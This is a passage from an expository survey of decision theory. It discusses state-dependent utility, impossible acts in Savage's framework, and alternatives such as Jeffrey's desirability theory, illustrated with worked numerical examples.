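The Q(s) in front cancels the Q(s) in the denominator, so every act keeps its expected utility and the agent's preferences are the same under both descriptions. For the husband, changing the probability that his wife lives from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the value of the prize if she lives by 0.5/0.8, which turns 4 into 2.5. Changing the probability that she dies from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the value of the prize if she dies by 0.5/0.2, which turns 1 into 2.5.

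*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows how much freedom this leaves. Someone could describe every agent who obeys Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, such as equal probabilities for all states, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities. We also can't tell from an agent's preferences which states she rules out. If she is indifferent between all the outcomes she might get in a state, she may think the state has no chance of being actual, or she may think it likely but not care what she gets in it.

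Savage's uniqueness theorem is still correct. If an agent's utilities are the same in every state, only one probability function fits her preferences. But his axioms do not guarantee this condition. State neutrality requires only that she rank outcomes in the same way whichever state is actual. The husband satisfies it, since he prefers $100 to nothing whether his wife lives or dies. He also satisfies P4 if every sum of money is worth four times as much to him when she lives. The axioms constrain how he ranks prizes within each state, but they do not determine how much a prize is worth to him in one state compared with another.

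Baccelli points out that the change affects utilities less than it affects probabilities. Within any state that matters to the agent, v multiplies every utility by the same number, so it ranks the outcomes as u did and keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The choices also fix the product of probability and utility. The husband's bet on survival is worth four times his bet on death in every row of the table. Someone who only wants to predict which bets he will take can therefore use the products without separating probability from utility, but his wife needs the probability itself because she wants to know her chances of survival.

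### Dollars and yen

The same point can be made without an emotion like the husband's grief. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld did so in 1990 with an example about money in two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is equally willing to bet on any of the three rates for a one-dollar prize. If a dollar has the same value to her at every rate, she assigns each rate a probability of 1/3.

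Now suppose an observer offers her prizes in yen. She is indifferent between winning ¥100 at the first rate, ¥125 at the second and ¥150 at the third, because each prize is worth a dollar when she receives it. If the observer assumes that a yen has the same value to her at every rate, he infers that

100 Q₁ = 125 Q₂ = 150 Q₃,

which makes the three probabilities about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Savage's method therefore gives two answers for the same person and the same states. Her dollar bets satisfy his axioms, and so do her yen bets. She breaks state neutrality only if both currencies are in the model, since she prefers ¥125 to a dollar at the first rate and a dollar to ¥125 at the third.

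The observer has to decide which currency keeps its value from state to state. Dollars would be a sensible choice if the bettor does all her shopping in New York, but the observer can't learn from her bets how useful the money will be to her in each state. Dollars may still be a poor choice if a change in the exchange rate would raise the price of the things she buys.

### Savage's reply to Aumann

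According to Baccelli, Savage answered that Aumann had described the outcomes badly. The husband wins either "$100, and the operation has succeeded" or "$100, and the operation has failed", rather than just $100. This is the same remedy as for lemonade on a cold day. It makes the assumption of constant utilities much more reasonable, because everything that affects the value of the prize is now part of the outcome.

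It would also give the decision theorist the comparison she lacks. She could offer the husband two outcomes, "wife alive, and $100" and "wife alive, and nothing", and let him choose which event yields the better one. If the difference between them is worth 4 to him in both states, he will be indifferent between the two events exactly when he thinks them equally likely, so his indifference will reveal his true probability of 0.5. But both bets give him a living wife in the state in which she dies, so the acts that could separate his beliefs from his desires are impossible.

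Savage was prepared to accept impossible combinations. When he imagined the wife dying "medically" and still coming home, he treated the act as strange but intelligible.

This removes the contradiction, because a person can die in the medical sense and recover in a story without being dead and alive at the same moment. But Savage removes it by changing the description, which won't work for every impossible outcome. For example, there is no "medical" sense of rottenness in which the cook could destroy a good egg that was rotten throughout.

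The new description still doesn't specify why the wife returns. The doctors might have misread a monitor, somebody might have found a new treatment, or there might have been a miracle. The reason could affect how much the husband cares about money. Suppose a miracle would leave him so overjoyed that an extra $100 would add only 1 to the value of the outcome, instead of 4. The bet on survival would then be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 more than winning nothing in either state, and the bet on death 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more. The decision theorist would again conclude that he thought his wife had a 0.8 chance of surviving. Savage could specify that the miracle leaves the husband's interest in money unchanged, but the decision theorist cannot verify that from the bets.

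The larger set of acts also doesn't give his preferences a unique explanation. The proof with P and Q does not depend on which acts are available, so it applies to impossible acts as well. The fuller outcomes do provide a better reason to assume that utilities are constant. This reason gets stronger as the outcomes include more of what the husband cares about, but each addition makes more of the required acts impossible.

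Baccelli also objects that if every outcome mentions its state, nobody can have a state-dependent utility, because no outcome really occurs in two states. Savage presented state neutrality as a condition that an agent's preferences might fail to meet. Under the new description, neither the husband nor anyone else can fail to meet it, even people whose dependence on the state is well understood, such as those who value money differently when they are ill.

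### Do bets reveal beliefs?

Baccelli considers several other ways the husband might react to his wife's death, to see when an observer following Savage would notice a problem.

A *cautious* husband would lose his taste for ambitious projects if his wife died, so x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. Suppose she has a 0.5 chance of surviving. He can bet on her death, or on the event that she survives and one of twenty specified tickets comes up in a draw from a hundred. The second event has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For a prize of $100, the bet on death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His choice of bet depends on the prize, which violates P4, so the observer knows that something is wrong.

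An *ascetic* husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then rather not have money. He therefore turns down a free bet that pays $1 if she dies. By Savage's definition, he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. His preferences violate state neutrality, so the observer can detect the problem here too.

A *devastated* husband would not care about money if his wife died, so he is indifferent between a bet on her death and no bet. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the observer concludes that he is certain she will live. Baccelli compares him to a political expert who thinks a candidate's victory would ruin her country. She may expect the candidate to win, but she doesn't care how much a bet on his victory would pay her.

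The husband whose prize was worth 4 or 1 and the devastated husband both have preferences that satisfy the axioms. In both cases the observer gets a precise probability that is wrong. This seems worse than the failures that show up as violations of the axioms, because the observer has no reason to look further.

#### Asking about imaginary chances

Baccelli favours a method that Karni and David Schmeidler devised. In it, the husband ranks lotteries that give stated chances of combinations such as "$100, and the operation has failed". None of these combinations is contradictory, because each pairs a prize with one state in which he could receive it.

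Suppose he says that if his wife's chance of surviving were 0.2, he would be indifferent between staking the $100 on her survival and on her death. Then 0.2 times the value of the prize if she lives equals 0.8 times its value if she dies, so the prize is worth four times as much to him if she lives. His actual bet on survival is also worth four times his actual bet on death. This difference in the prize's value fully explains the difference between the bets, so he must think survival and death equally likely.

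The method does not recover the devastated husband's probability, since he would not care about the prize whatever chance of his wife's death was stated. But the observer would at least learn from his answers that he would not care about the money if she died, and so would know that the bets do not determine his probability.

The drawback is that some of these preferences are no longer choices. The husband can say what he would choose if he thought his wife's chance of survival was 0.2. But the full method also requires him to compare lotteries with different chances of survival, such as a 0.2 chance with $100 and a 0.9 chance with nothing. Baccelli observes that no one faces such a choice, because a person acts on one set of beliefs at a time. He thinks any complete solution must go beyond choices in some similar way. The method therefore relies on answers to questions, which Savage distrusted;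 he wanted to rely on behaviour instead.

#### Bets that the agent can influence

Bets can also be a poor guide to an agent's beliefs if the agent can affect the event. An archer who will receive $100 for missing a target has an incentive to miss, so accepting the bet reveals little about how good a shot he thinks he is. Baccelli separates this from the problem of state-dependent utility, since the husband in that example has no influence over the operation.

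In his later paper, Baccelli shows that an observer may not be able to tell from an agent's preferences whether she believes that her acts influence the states, although Savage's formula uses the same P(s) for every act. Suppose a manager accepts a contract that pays a bonus if sales reach a target. An observer thinks the bonus is worth 4 to her and that she sees a 0.5 chance of earning it, so the contract is worth 2. In fact she expects the contract to make her work harder, which would raise her chance to 0.8 but lower her utility by 1.2 whether or not she succeeded. The contract is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 1.2 = 2, the same value the observer calculated.

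If the disutility of effort cancelled the improved chances in this way for every contract, her preferences would obey Savage's axioms even though she believed that her choice affected the sales. Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice. But because it is possible, an observer cannot strictly infer from someone's obedience to the axioms that she regards the states as outside her control. The observer has to get that causal information from another source.

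### Acts that are better in every state

Savage's theory has another problem, which would remain even if every outcome were possible in every state. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 forum post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, argues that an agent who obeys Savage's axioms will be indifferent between some pairs of acts even though one act in each pair is better in every state.

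Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage treats every set of states as an event, and his axioms imply that any event with positive probability contains a smaller event with half that probability. A single state contains no smaller event except the empty one, so each state must have probability zero. Any finite number of states together also has probability zero, although all the states together have probability 1. This is consistent because Savage requires probabilities to add up only for finite collections of events.

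Suppose one act has a utility of 0 in every state, and a second has a utility of 1/n in state n, so 1 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, and so on. The second act is better in every state. But the first 999 states have a total probability of zero, and in the remaining states the second act has a utility of at most 1/1,000. Its expected utility is therefore at most 1/1,000. The same reasoning with the first 999,999 states shows that it is at most 1/1,000,000. Since we can make this limit as small as we like, the second act's expected utility is zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

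The states here form an infinite list. Larger infinite sets, such as the points on a line, cannot be listed this way, and the post's result for them depends on an additional assumption in set theory, the axiom of constructibility. Peter Wakker in 1993 and Maxwell Stinchcombe in 1997 had found related violations. The post claims to go further by showing that the problem affects every probability function Savage's axioms allow, not just specially chosen examples.

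The example also needs infinitely many outcomes, so that the improvements can shrink towards zero. If an agent recognised only finitely many outcomes, there would be a smallest possible improvement. An act that was never worse, and was better by at least that amount on an event of positive probability, would then always have a higher expected utility. The problem doesn't arise for the cook, because she has only six outcomes.

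The post's author suspects that the *universal domain*, which admits every set of states as an event and every function as an act, is mainly responsible, but has not been able to separate its effect from that of particular axioms, including P4 and the formal version of the sure-thing principle. A possible repair is to recognise fewer events and require probabilities to add up over infinite lists of them as well as finite ones. If the states form an infinite list, some individual states would then have positive probabilities, and the second act would rank higher. Removing contradictory pairs would not help, because neither act contains anything contradictory.

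## Keeping Savage's method with fewer acts

Several theorists have tried to keep Savage's method while requiring preferences about fewer functions from states to outcomes. To deal with the incoherent functions, Schipper considers removing the troublesome states, removing the troublesome acts, or keeping both and tolerating the contradictions, but finds none of these options satisfactory.

### Removing states

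The first remedy keeps only the states in which every outcome would follow from at least one available action. In Schipper's example of the firm, two states remain. In one, only owning the firm pays $100, and in the other, only not owning it does. All four functions on these states make sense, including the two constant ones.

The smaller model omits the states in which the agent gets $100 whatever she does, or nothing whatever she does. This amounts to giving them probability zero, although nothing in her choices supports that. She may think it quite likely that owning the firm makes no difference, and an observer who uses this model cannot measure that belief.

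The remedy works even less well for the cook. Her three acts can produce at most three outcomes in any one state, but her table contains six, so neither state passes the test. She would have no states left.

### Removing acts

The second remedy keeps every state but admits only coherent acts, which leaves four of the sixteen functions in the firm example and nine of the thirty-six in the cook example. But choices among so few acts reveal less about the agent's beliefs.

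In Fishburn's example, a young man will propose to either Alice or Betsy, and he stays single if both would refuse him. Every coherent act has the same outcome in that state, so his choices cannot show how likely he thinks that state is.

The cook has three possible outcomes if the egg is good and three others if it is rotten. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that she gives a good egg a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. He can rescale her utilities as with the husband's bets, multiplying those of the good-egg outcomes by 1.8 and those of the rotten-egg outcomes by 0.2. All nine coherent acts then keep their expected utilities, so he could not discover his mistake from her choices among them. Savage's assumption of constant utilities does not rule out this rescaling, because no outcome occurs in both states.

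In 1999 the economist Peter Hammond published a theory in which the set of possible consequences varies from state to state. Fishburn had discussed a similar approach in 1970. According to Schipper, all such theories require at least two possible consequences in every state. The cook's states meet this condition, but the young man's state in which both women would refuse does not. To apply these theories to him, we would have to drop that state, as in the first remedy.

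#### When a state with one outcome matters

An agent who maximises expected utility can safely ignore a state in which every act has the same outcome, because the state adds the same amount to the value of every act. Schipper shows that this is not always safe under *maxmin expected utility*, a rule for agents who do not settle on a single probability function. Such an agent calculates the expected utility of each act under every probability function she considers reasonable, and chooses the act whose lowest result is highest.

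In his example she considers two probability functions, p and q. Dollars measure utility.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act a** | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| **Act b** | $36 | $60 | −$36 |
| **Probability under p** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Probability under q** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

She loses $36 in state 3 whatever she does. If we remove that state and rescale the other probabilities, states 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2 under p, but 1/3 and 2/3 respectively under q.

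| | Value under p | Value under q | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act a, with state 3** | 32 | 24 | **24** |
| **Act b, with state 3** | 20 | 30 | **20** |
| **Act a, without state 3** | 66 | 44 | **44** |
| **Act b, without state 3** | 48 | 52 | **48** |

She chooses a when the model includes state 3 and b when it does not. An agent who used only p would choose a in both cases, and one who used only q would choose b in both.

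The reversal occurs because p and q give state 3 different probabilities. Act a does worse under q, which gives the shared loss a probability of 1/4, and act b does worse under p, which gives it 1/3, so the loss counts more heavily against b. If p and q gave state 3 the same probability, removing it would not change her choice.

### Tolerating incoherent acts

The third remedy is to keep every function, as Savage did. He told Aumann that he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". Writing 45 years later, Schipper thought nothing better had come along. He mentions that logicians have developed models with impossible worlds, which might represent contradictory acts. But an experimenter would still have to offer people a choice between such acts, and it is unclear how she could always do this. Schipper concludes that decision theory relies less on observable choices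 than its practitioners often claim.

### Two constant acts instead of all of them

An observer could not measure the cook's probabilities from coherent acts because her two states had no outcome in common. Gaifman and Liu (2015) use two outcomes that can occur in every state, and show that the only constant acts Savage's method then needs are the two that yield those outcomes.

Suppose the cook's flatmate offers to take all six eggs and then either buy her breakfast at a café or leave her without any. Both outcomes are possible whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. The flatmate can also let the choice between them depend on the egg, or on a draw from a thousand numbered tickets. An observer can now measure the cook's probabilities and utilities in four steps:

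1. *Fix the scale.* He gives the café breakfast a utility of 1 and no breakfast a utility of 0.
2. *Find the probabilities.* He compares bets on the egg with bets on the tickets, using the two breakfasts as prizes. Suppose this gives a good egg a probability of 0.9, as before.
3. *Match each act with a bet.* For any act ranked between the two constant acts, he looks for an event E such that she is indifferent between the act and "café breakfast if E, otherwise no breakfast". The utility of the act is P(E). If she is indifferent between using the saucer and a bet with 930 winning tickets, using the saucer has a utility of 0.93.
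4. *Match each part of an act with a bet.* He takes an outcome x and the event A in which it occurs, and replaces everything outside A with no breakfast. He matches this new act with a bet, as in step 3, and divides its utility by P(A).

The last step gives the utility of an outcome *in an event*:

u(A, x) = U(x if A, otherwise no breakfast) / P(A).

For example, suppose "six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash if the egg is good, otherwise no breakfast" matches a bet with 855 winning tickets. The outcome then has a utility of 0.855/0.9 = 0.95 when the egg is good. These invented numbers agree with the utilities in the first section, divided by 100.

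| Outcome | Event | Winning tickets | Utility in that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-egg omelette | good | 900 | 1.00 |
| Six-egg omelette and a saucer | good | 855 | 0.95 |
| Five-egg omelette and a good egg destroyed | good | 630 | 0.70 |
| Ruined bowl | rotten | 0 | 0.00 |
| Five-egg omelette and a saucer | rotten | 75 | 0.75 |
| Five-egg omelette | rotten | 80 | 0.80 |

To find the value of an act, he adds the tickets for its two parts. The saucer gets 855 + 75 = 930, the bowl gets 900 and the bin gets 710. The sure-thing principle justifies adding them because it lets him replace one part of an act with a bet of equal value without changing how she ranks the whole act.

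An act that the cook prefers to the café breakfast needs a different comparison. The observer can offer her a gamble in which she gets the act if one of a specified set of tickets comes up, and no breakfast otherwise. If she is indifferent between this gamble and getting the café breakfast for sure when the set contains half the tickets, the act has a utility of 2.

With the two new outcomes, the cook has eight outcomes and two states, so Savage would require preferences about 64 functions, even without the tickets. Gaifman and Liu need only 25, because each state has five possible outcomes. None of these 25 functions assigns a state an outcome that contradicts it, so nobody has to decide what a six-egg omelette would be worth if the egg were rotten.

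#### What cut-and-paste still requires

Gaifman and Liu's construction does not remove impossible dependences. In their later paper, they observe that Savage took for granted a property of acts that they call *cut-and-paste*, and they keep it. Under this property, if f and g are acts and E is an event, then "f if E, otherwise g" must also be an act. Pasting together the cook's three original acts gives "bowl if good, throw away if rotten" and five other plans that would require her to see through the shell. Restricting the model to Schipper's coherent acts has the same result, since any combination of coherent acts is also coherent.

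The two constant outcomes must also be able to depend on every event. This is easy with breakfasts, because the flatmate can open the egg before deciding whether to pay for one. But if the two outcomes were peace and a nuclear attack, step 2 would require an attack to depend on a coin toss, as in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. We can choose more convenient prizes, but the theorem doesn't specify which outcomes an agent could make depend on which events.

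#### What else the theorem assumes

Each of the two constant outcomes also needs to have the same value in every state. Otherwise the observer will get the probabilities wrong, as the decision theorist did with the husband's bets on his wife's operation. Gaifman and Liu avoid transferring outcomes to states where those outcomes are impossible, but they do not show how to tell whether an outcome keeps its value across the states where it is possible.

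In the first paper, the utility of any other outcome can depend on the event in which it occurs. If the cook enjoyed a six-egg omelette more on mornings when an even-numbered ticket came up, the observer could record two utilities for it. The second paper assigns a single utility to each *feasible* outcome, meaning one that some act yields in an event of positive probability. This requires also assuming that the outcome is worth the same in every event where it can occur.

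The main result covers only *simple acts*, which have finitely many outcomes. The first paper extends it to some acts with an infinite list of outcomes, but not to acts whose outcomes vary continuously. Savage considered a restriction to simple acts but resisted it. One argument for the restriction is that a human lifetime has only finitely many possible lengths if we round it to the nearest microsecond and rule out lifetimes of more than a thousand years. He thought this kind of argument would prove too much, because it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's main aim was to give a philosophical foundation for subjective probability, and that people choose among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes.

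Infinitely many events are still necessary, but the second paper shows that they can form a list, whereas Savage's proof requires a set too large to list. The smaller set may not include an event with probability exactly one half. If no bet matches an act exactly, the observer can use a series of bets that come ever closer to it.

### Taking the utilities as given

Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, needs even fewer acts. He too assumes two constant acts, one better than the other. He requires only that each of them can replace part of any act on certain events, such as the event that the act's outcome has a utility above some level. He does not require that parts of two arbitrary acts can be combined.

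For the cook, this reduces the 25 functions to 19 by removing exactly her six unavailable plans. Some of the remaining functions still require information that she lacks. One gives her a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash if the sixth egg is good, and no breakfast if it is rotten. To arrange this without spoiling the other five eggs, the flatmate would need to know whether the sixth was good before the cook broke it.

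In return, Cassese assumes more. He starts with a value for every act and a utility for every outcome, and asks when the two are consistent. His test uses *psychological gambles*, in which the agent divides a stake of at most one unit among a finite number of acts. The values and utilities are *coherent* if, whenever one gamble is at least as good as another in every state, it also has at least as high a total value.

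Suppose the café breakfast is worth 100 and no breakfast is worth 0. The cook puts half her stake on the bowl, and half on an act that gives her the café breakfast if the egg is rotten and nothing if it is good. Her weighted utility is 50 in either state. It is also 50 in either state if she divides the stake between the two constant acts. These two ways of dividing the stake must therefore have the same value, so if she values the bowl at 90, she must value the other act at 10 to be coherent.

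Cassese proves that coherence is equivalent to an expected utility formula with a unique probability function on the relevant events. If an act's outcomes have unbounded utilities, its value may include an extra term, which he calls a bubble. This term is zero for acts with finitely many outcomes.

His theorem gives the conditions under which given values and utilities fit together, but it cannot be used to discover the utilities. A cook who wants to find out how much she minds wasting an egg would need another method. He suggests that separate measures may suit cases where an agent chooses the acts and her employer judges them by their consequences.

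### Acts with outcomes in only some states

A more radical change is to let an act have no outcome in some states. Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, represent acts as functions that assign outcomes only to the states in some event of positive probability. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the example of a traveller who takes a plane and so cannot have a car crash on the way. Savage would require her act to have an outcome even in the state where her car crashes, while Luce and Krantz require outcomes only in the states compatible with flying.

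Suppose her probabilities and utilities are as follows.

| | Plane on time (0.57) | Plane late (0.03) | Car arrives safely (0.36) | Car crashes (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fly** | 100 | 60 | – | – |
| **Drive** | – | – | 90 | 0 |

If an act f has outcomes only in event A, its value is

U(f) = Σ P(s given A) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states in A. Flying is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98, and driving is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81. The blank cells need no utilities.

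#### Spohn's objection

Spohn points out that the states in which flying has an outcome are just the states in which she flies. Their probabilities add up to 0.6, so the model gives her a 0.6 probability of flying. He holds that no adequate decision model should assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between.

One reason is that these probabilities do not affect the choice. If she had a 0.2 probability of flying, and the chances of a delay or a crash given each act stayed the same, flying and driving would still be worth 98 and 81. We therefore cannot infer the 0.6 from her preference between them. Spohn adds that we cannot measure it with bets. If someone offers her enough money to drive, she will drive, however unlikely she had thought it.

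People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear shorts outdoors next winter." Spohn interprets this as a prediction about circumstances, meaning that the speaker thinks it unlikely that the weather, or a large enough bribe, will make wearing shorts the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz disagree with his principle and argue that probabilities for one's own acts are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

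The problem extends to any event the agent can influence. The student's chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not, so an overall probability of 0.6 of passing would imply a probability of 0.5 that she studies. By Spohn's principle, an event can have an unconditional probability only if it does not depend on the agent's act. The traveller's four states are then unsuitable, and there is no reason to leave any cells blank.

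#### What conditional acts can measure

Spohn therefore interprets conditional acts instead as ordinary acts, with outcomes in every state, which the agent evaluates while supposing that she has learned something. This fits the assumptions that Luce and Krantz need for their proof, under which every conditional act is part of an act defined on all the states.

For the cook, we can value the saucer supposing that the egg is good, supposing that it is rotten, and supposing neither. These values are 95, 75 and 93. The last must be the average of the other two, weighted by their probabilities:

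93 = P(good) × 95 + (1 − P(good)) × 75.

This gives a probability of 0.9, even though the two states share no outcome. But some of the comparisons are no longer choices. For example, nobody can offer her a choice between using the saucer with a good egg and using it with a rotten one.

Spohn concludes that Luce and Krantz improved on Savage's treatment of utilities, although they had hoped to improve his treatment of probabilities. Spohn's general version of their formula assigns utilities only to pairs of states and outcomes that some act in the model could bring about. For example, a six-egg omelette can have a utility when the sixth egg is good but no defined utility when that egg is rotten.

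#### A separate set of probabilities for each act

Spohn prefers a model of Fishburn's, in which the description of each outcome includes the relevant facts about the state, and each act has its own probabilities for the outcomes. The value of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P_f(c) · u(c),

where P_f(c) is the probability of outcome c if the agent does f. The student can use 0.9 and 0.3 as her chances of passing without giving any probability to studying. The cook can leave the six-egg omelette with a rotten egg off the list of outcomes.

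The drawback is that an observer now has to find a different probability function for every act. Spohn thought it hopeless to derive so many from preferences alone. Michael Balch and Fishburn did derive them, but only by using lotteries whose chances were given in advance. Spohn objected that this assumes the agent's probabilities agree with the stated chances, and so takes for granted many of the beliefs that were supposed to be derived from preferences.

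In a later review, Fishburn acknowledges that Krantz and others had made a similar complaint about lottery methods in general. He replies that we can at least partly meet it by including the lottery's random device in the states. We can then tell from the agent's preferences whether she regards the device's results as equally likely. He also notes that theories with lotteries usually allow more freedom in choosing the set of acts.

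Even if we can measure P_f(c), Fishburn's formula does not specify whether that probability should reflect what the act would cause or what it would be evidence for. The formula alone therefore does not settle Newcomb's problem.

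## Treating acts, states and outcomes as propositions

Fishburn's model needs a separate set of probabilities for each act. Richard Jeffrey used a single set that also covers the acts themselves. In the theory he published in 1965, "the cook uses the bowl", "the sixth egg is rotten" and "there is a six-egg omelette" are all *propositions*. The cook can believe and want each of them to some degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acts differ from other propositions only in that she has the power to make them true.

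We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Jeffrey's propositions form a *Boolean algebra*, which means that if A and B are in the collection, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The algebra contains a tautology, T, which is true in every world, and a contradiction, which is true in none. The agent has to rank every proposition in the algebra except the contradiction, but she does not have to rank every function from states to outcomes.

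### Desirability

Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its *desirability*. It is the average value of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ given A) · Des(Aᵢ),

where the Aᵢ are incompatible with one another and together cover every way in which A could be true.

To apply this to the cook, we need a probability for each of her acts. Suppose she assigns probability 0.2 to using the bowl, 0.7 to using the saucer and 0.1 to throwing the egg away. The egg is good with probability 0.9 whatever she does.

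| | Good: probability | Good: desirability | Rotten: probability | Rotten: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowl** | 0.18 | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **Saucer** | 0.63 | 95 | 0.07 | 75 |
| **Throw away** | 0.09 | 70 | 0.01 | 80 |

The desirability of using the bowl is (0.18 × 100 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.2 = 90, and the desirabilities of the other two acts are 93 and 71. Savage's formula gave the same values. According to *Lecture 3* (Briggs 2014), the two formulas must agree if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and each combination of an act and a state allows exactly one outcome.

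The proposition that there is a six-egg omelette, with or without a saucer to wash, is true in two of the six cells, so its desirability is (0.18 × 100 + 0.63 × 95) / 0.81, or about 96.1. The table has no cell for a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. For the cook, "there is a six-egg omelette and the sixth egg is rotten" is true in no possible world, so it is not in her ranking and needs no value. Savage needed a value for it because his constant act produces a six-egg omelette even in the state where the sixth egg is rotten.

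States have desirabilities too. The desirability of "the egg is rotten" is (0.02 × 0 + 0.07 × 75 + 0.01 × 80) / 0.1 = 60.5. This figure depends on what she expects to do. If she were nearly certain to use the bowl, a rotten egg would be much worse news, and the figure would be close to 0.

Even the 100 in the first cell is an average, because the cook might eat her omelette in peace or the telephone might ring. The algebra is *atomless*, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones. Broome points out that no proposition can therefore be an outcome in Savage's sense, since the value of such an outcome does not depend on any probabilities. Jeffrey's agent never has to decide whether "a refreshing swim" is a complete enough description, because she can value the swim at its average and divide it further when she needs to.

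There is another way to write the formula, which helps with the proofs. Let ν(A) be the probability of A multiplied by its desirability. Like probability, ν adds up over incompatible propositions, but it can be negative, so mathematicians call it a *signed measure*. Desirability is then a quotient:

Des(A) = ν(A) / P(A).

For the six-egg omelette, ν is 18 + 59.85 = 77.85, and dividing by 0.81 gives 96.1 again.

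### Averaging and impartiality

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms. Here A ≻ B means "she prefers A to B", A ~ B means "she is indifferent between them", and A ∨ B means "A or B".

*Averaging* applies to any incompatible A and B:

- if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A ∨ B) ≻ B;
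- if A ~ B, then A ~ (A ∨ B) ~ B.

"A or B" is never better than both A and B, or worse than both. For the cook, "I use the bowl or the saucer" is worth (0.2 × 90 + 0.7 × 93) / 0.9, or about 92.3, which lies between 90 and 93. It is closer to 93 because she thinks she is more likely to use the saucer. Weighting the two acts equally, as if a fair coin decided between them, would give 91.5, but Jeffrey's theory weights them by her own probabilities.

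Averaging is much weaker than the sure-thing principle and does not directly conflict with Allais's preferences. It also does not require states to be independent of the acts, so the student can keep "pass" and "fail" as her columns.

*Impartiality* applies when A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A ~ B, C is better or worse than both, and (A ∨ C) ~ (B ∨ C). It requires that (A ∨ D) ~ (B ∨ D) for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

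The axiom provides a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Let A and B be worth 10 each, and let C be worth 0 and have probability 0.2. If A and B also have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 5. If B had probability 0.3, "B or C" would be worth 3 / 0.5 = 6, and the agent would prefer it. Indifference between "A or C" and "B or C" therefore shows that A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires the same result whichever third proposition we use.

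Savage's P4 plays a similar role to Jeffrey's impartiality axiom. Jeffrey did not claim that impartiality was obvious: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome agrees that we can only explain impartiality by assuming some of the expected utility theory it is supposed to support, but he thinks the same is true of P4.

### Gambles and coincidences

Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries that they think cannot occur. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey as saying that the main virtue of his theory was that it made "no use of the notion of a gamble or of any other causal notion".

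A gamble is a causal notion because, as Broome explains, setting one up requires changing what depends on what. His example is a gamble that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss cannot determine the weather, so anyone who ranks this gamble has to imagine a world that works differently from their own.

Jeffrey's algebra does contain a proposition resembling Broome's gamble. If "heads" and "fine" are propositions, then so is "heads and fine, or tails and wet". It could easily be true, but only by coincidence. Suppose the coin is fair, the chance of fine weather is 0.8 however it lands, and fine weather is worth 10 and wet weather 0. The proposition has probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and its desirability is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8. Savage's act, in which the coin controls the weather, would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

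The two numbers differ because learning that the proposition is true would not change the agent's beliefs about the weather. She would think that the weather was probably fine and that the coin had therefore probably landed heads. Similarly, an agent who considers a coin and a war can rank the coincidence without supposing that the coin affects the war.

### Causal beliefs in the choice of possibilities

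Jeffrey's theory has no symbol for causation, but the cook's causal beliefs still affect her table. Because of them, the table has no six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. A cook who thought that a rotten egg sometimes went unnoticed would divide "bowl and rotten" into two cells, one of them for that omelette. She would give the new cell a probability and a desirability, perhaps 20 because she might fall ill. She could do this without imagining a miracle, since she already has some idea of how such an omelette could come about.

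Jeffrey's claim is best understood as a claim about the formal theory. The theory does not require the agent to suspend her causal beliefs, which she uses to judge which propositions are possible and how probable they are.

However, a probability does not record why it was assigned. The cook gives the rotten six-egg omelette a probability of zero because of how eggs work. Someone facing an infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem gives zero probability to taking both boxes and finding the million only because she trusts the predictor. The algebra excludes both possibilities in the same way, but a causal theorist wants to keep the second.

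### What preferences leave undetermined

If a decision theory gives up gambles, an agent's preferences may not determine her probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose an agent cares only about whether A is true. She thinks A and not-A are equally likely, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. An observer can describe the same preferences by saying that A has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, while not-A has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. The table adds a fair coin, which she does not care about, to show that the ranking stays the same for mixed propositions.

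| Proposition | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.667 |
| **A, or else not-A with heads** | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 |
| **Not-A, or else A with heads** | −0.333 | −0.4 |
| **Not-A** | −1 | −2 |

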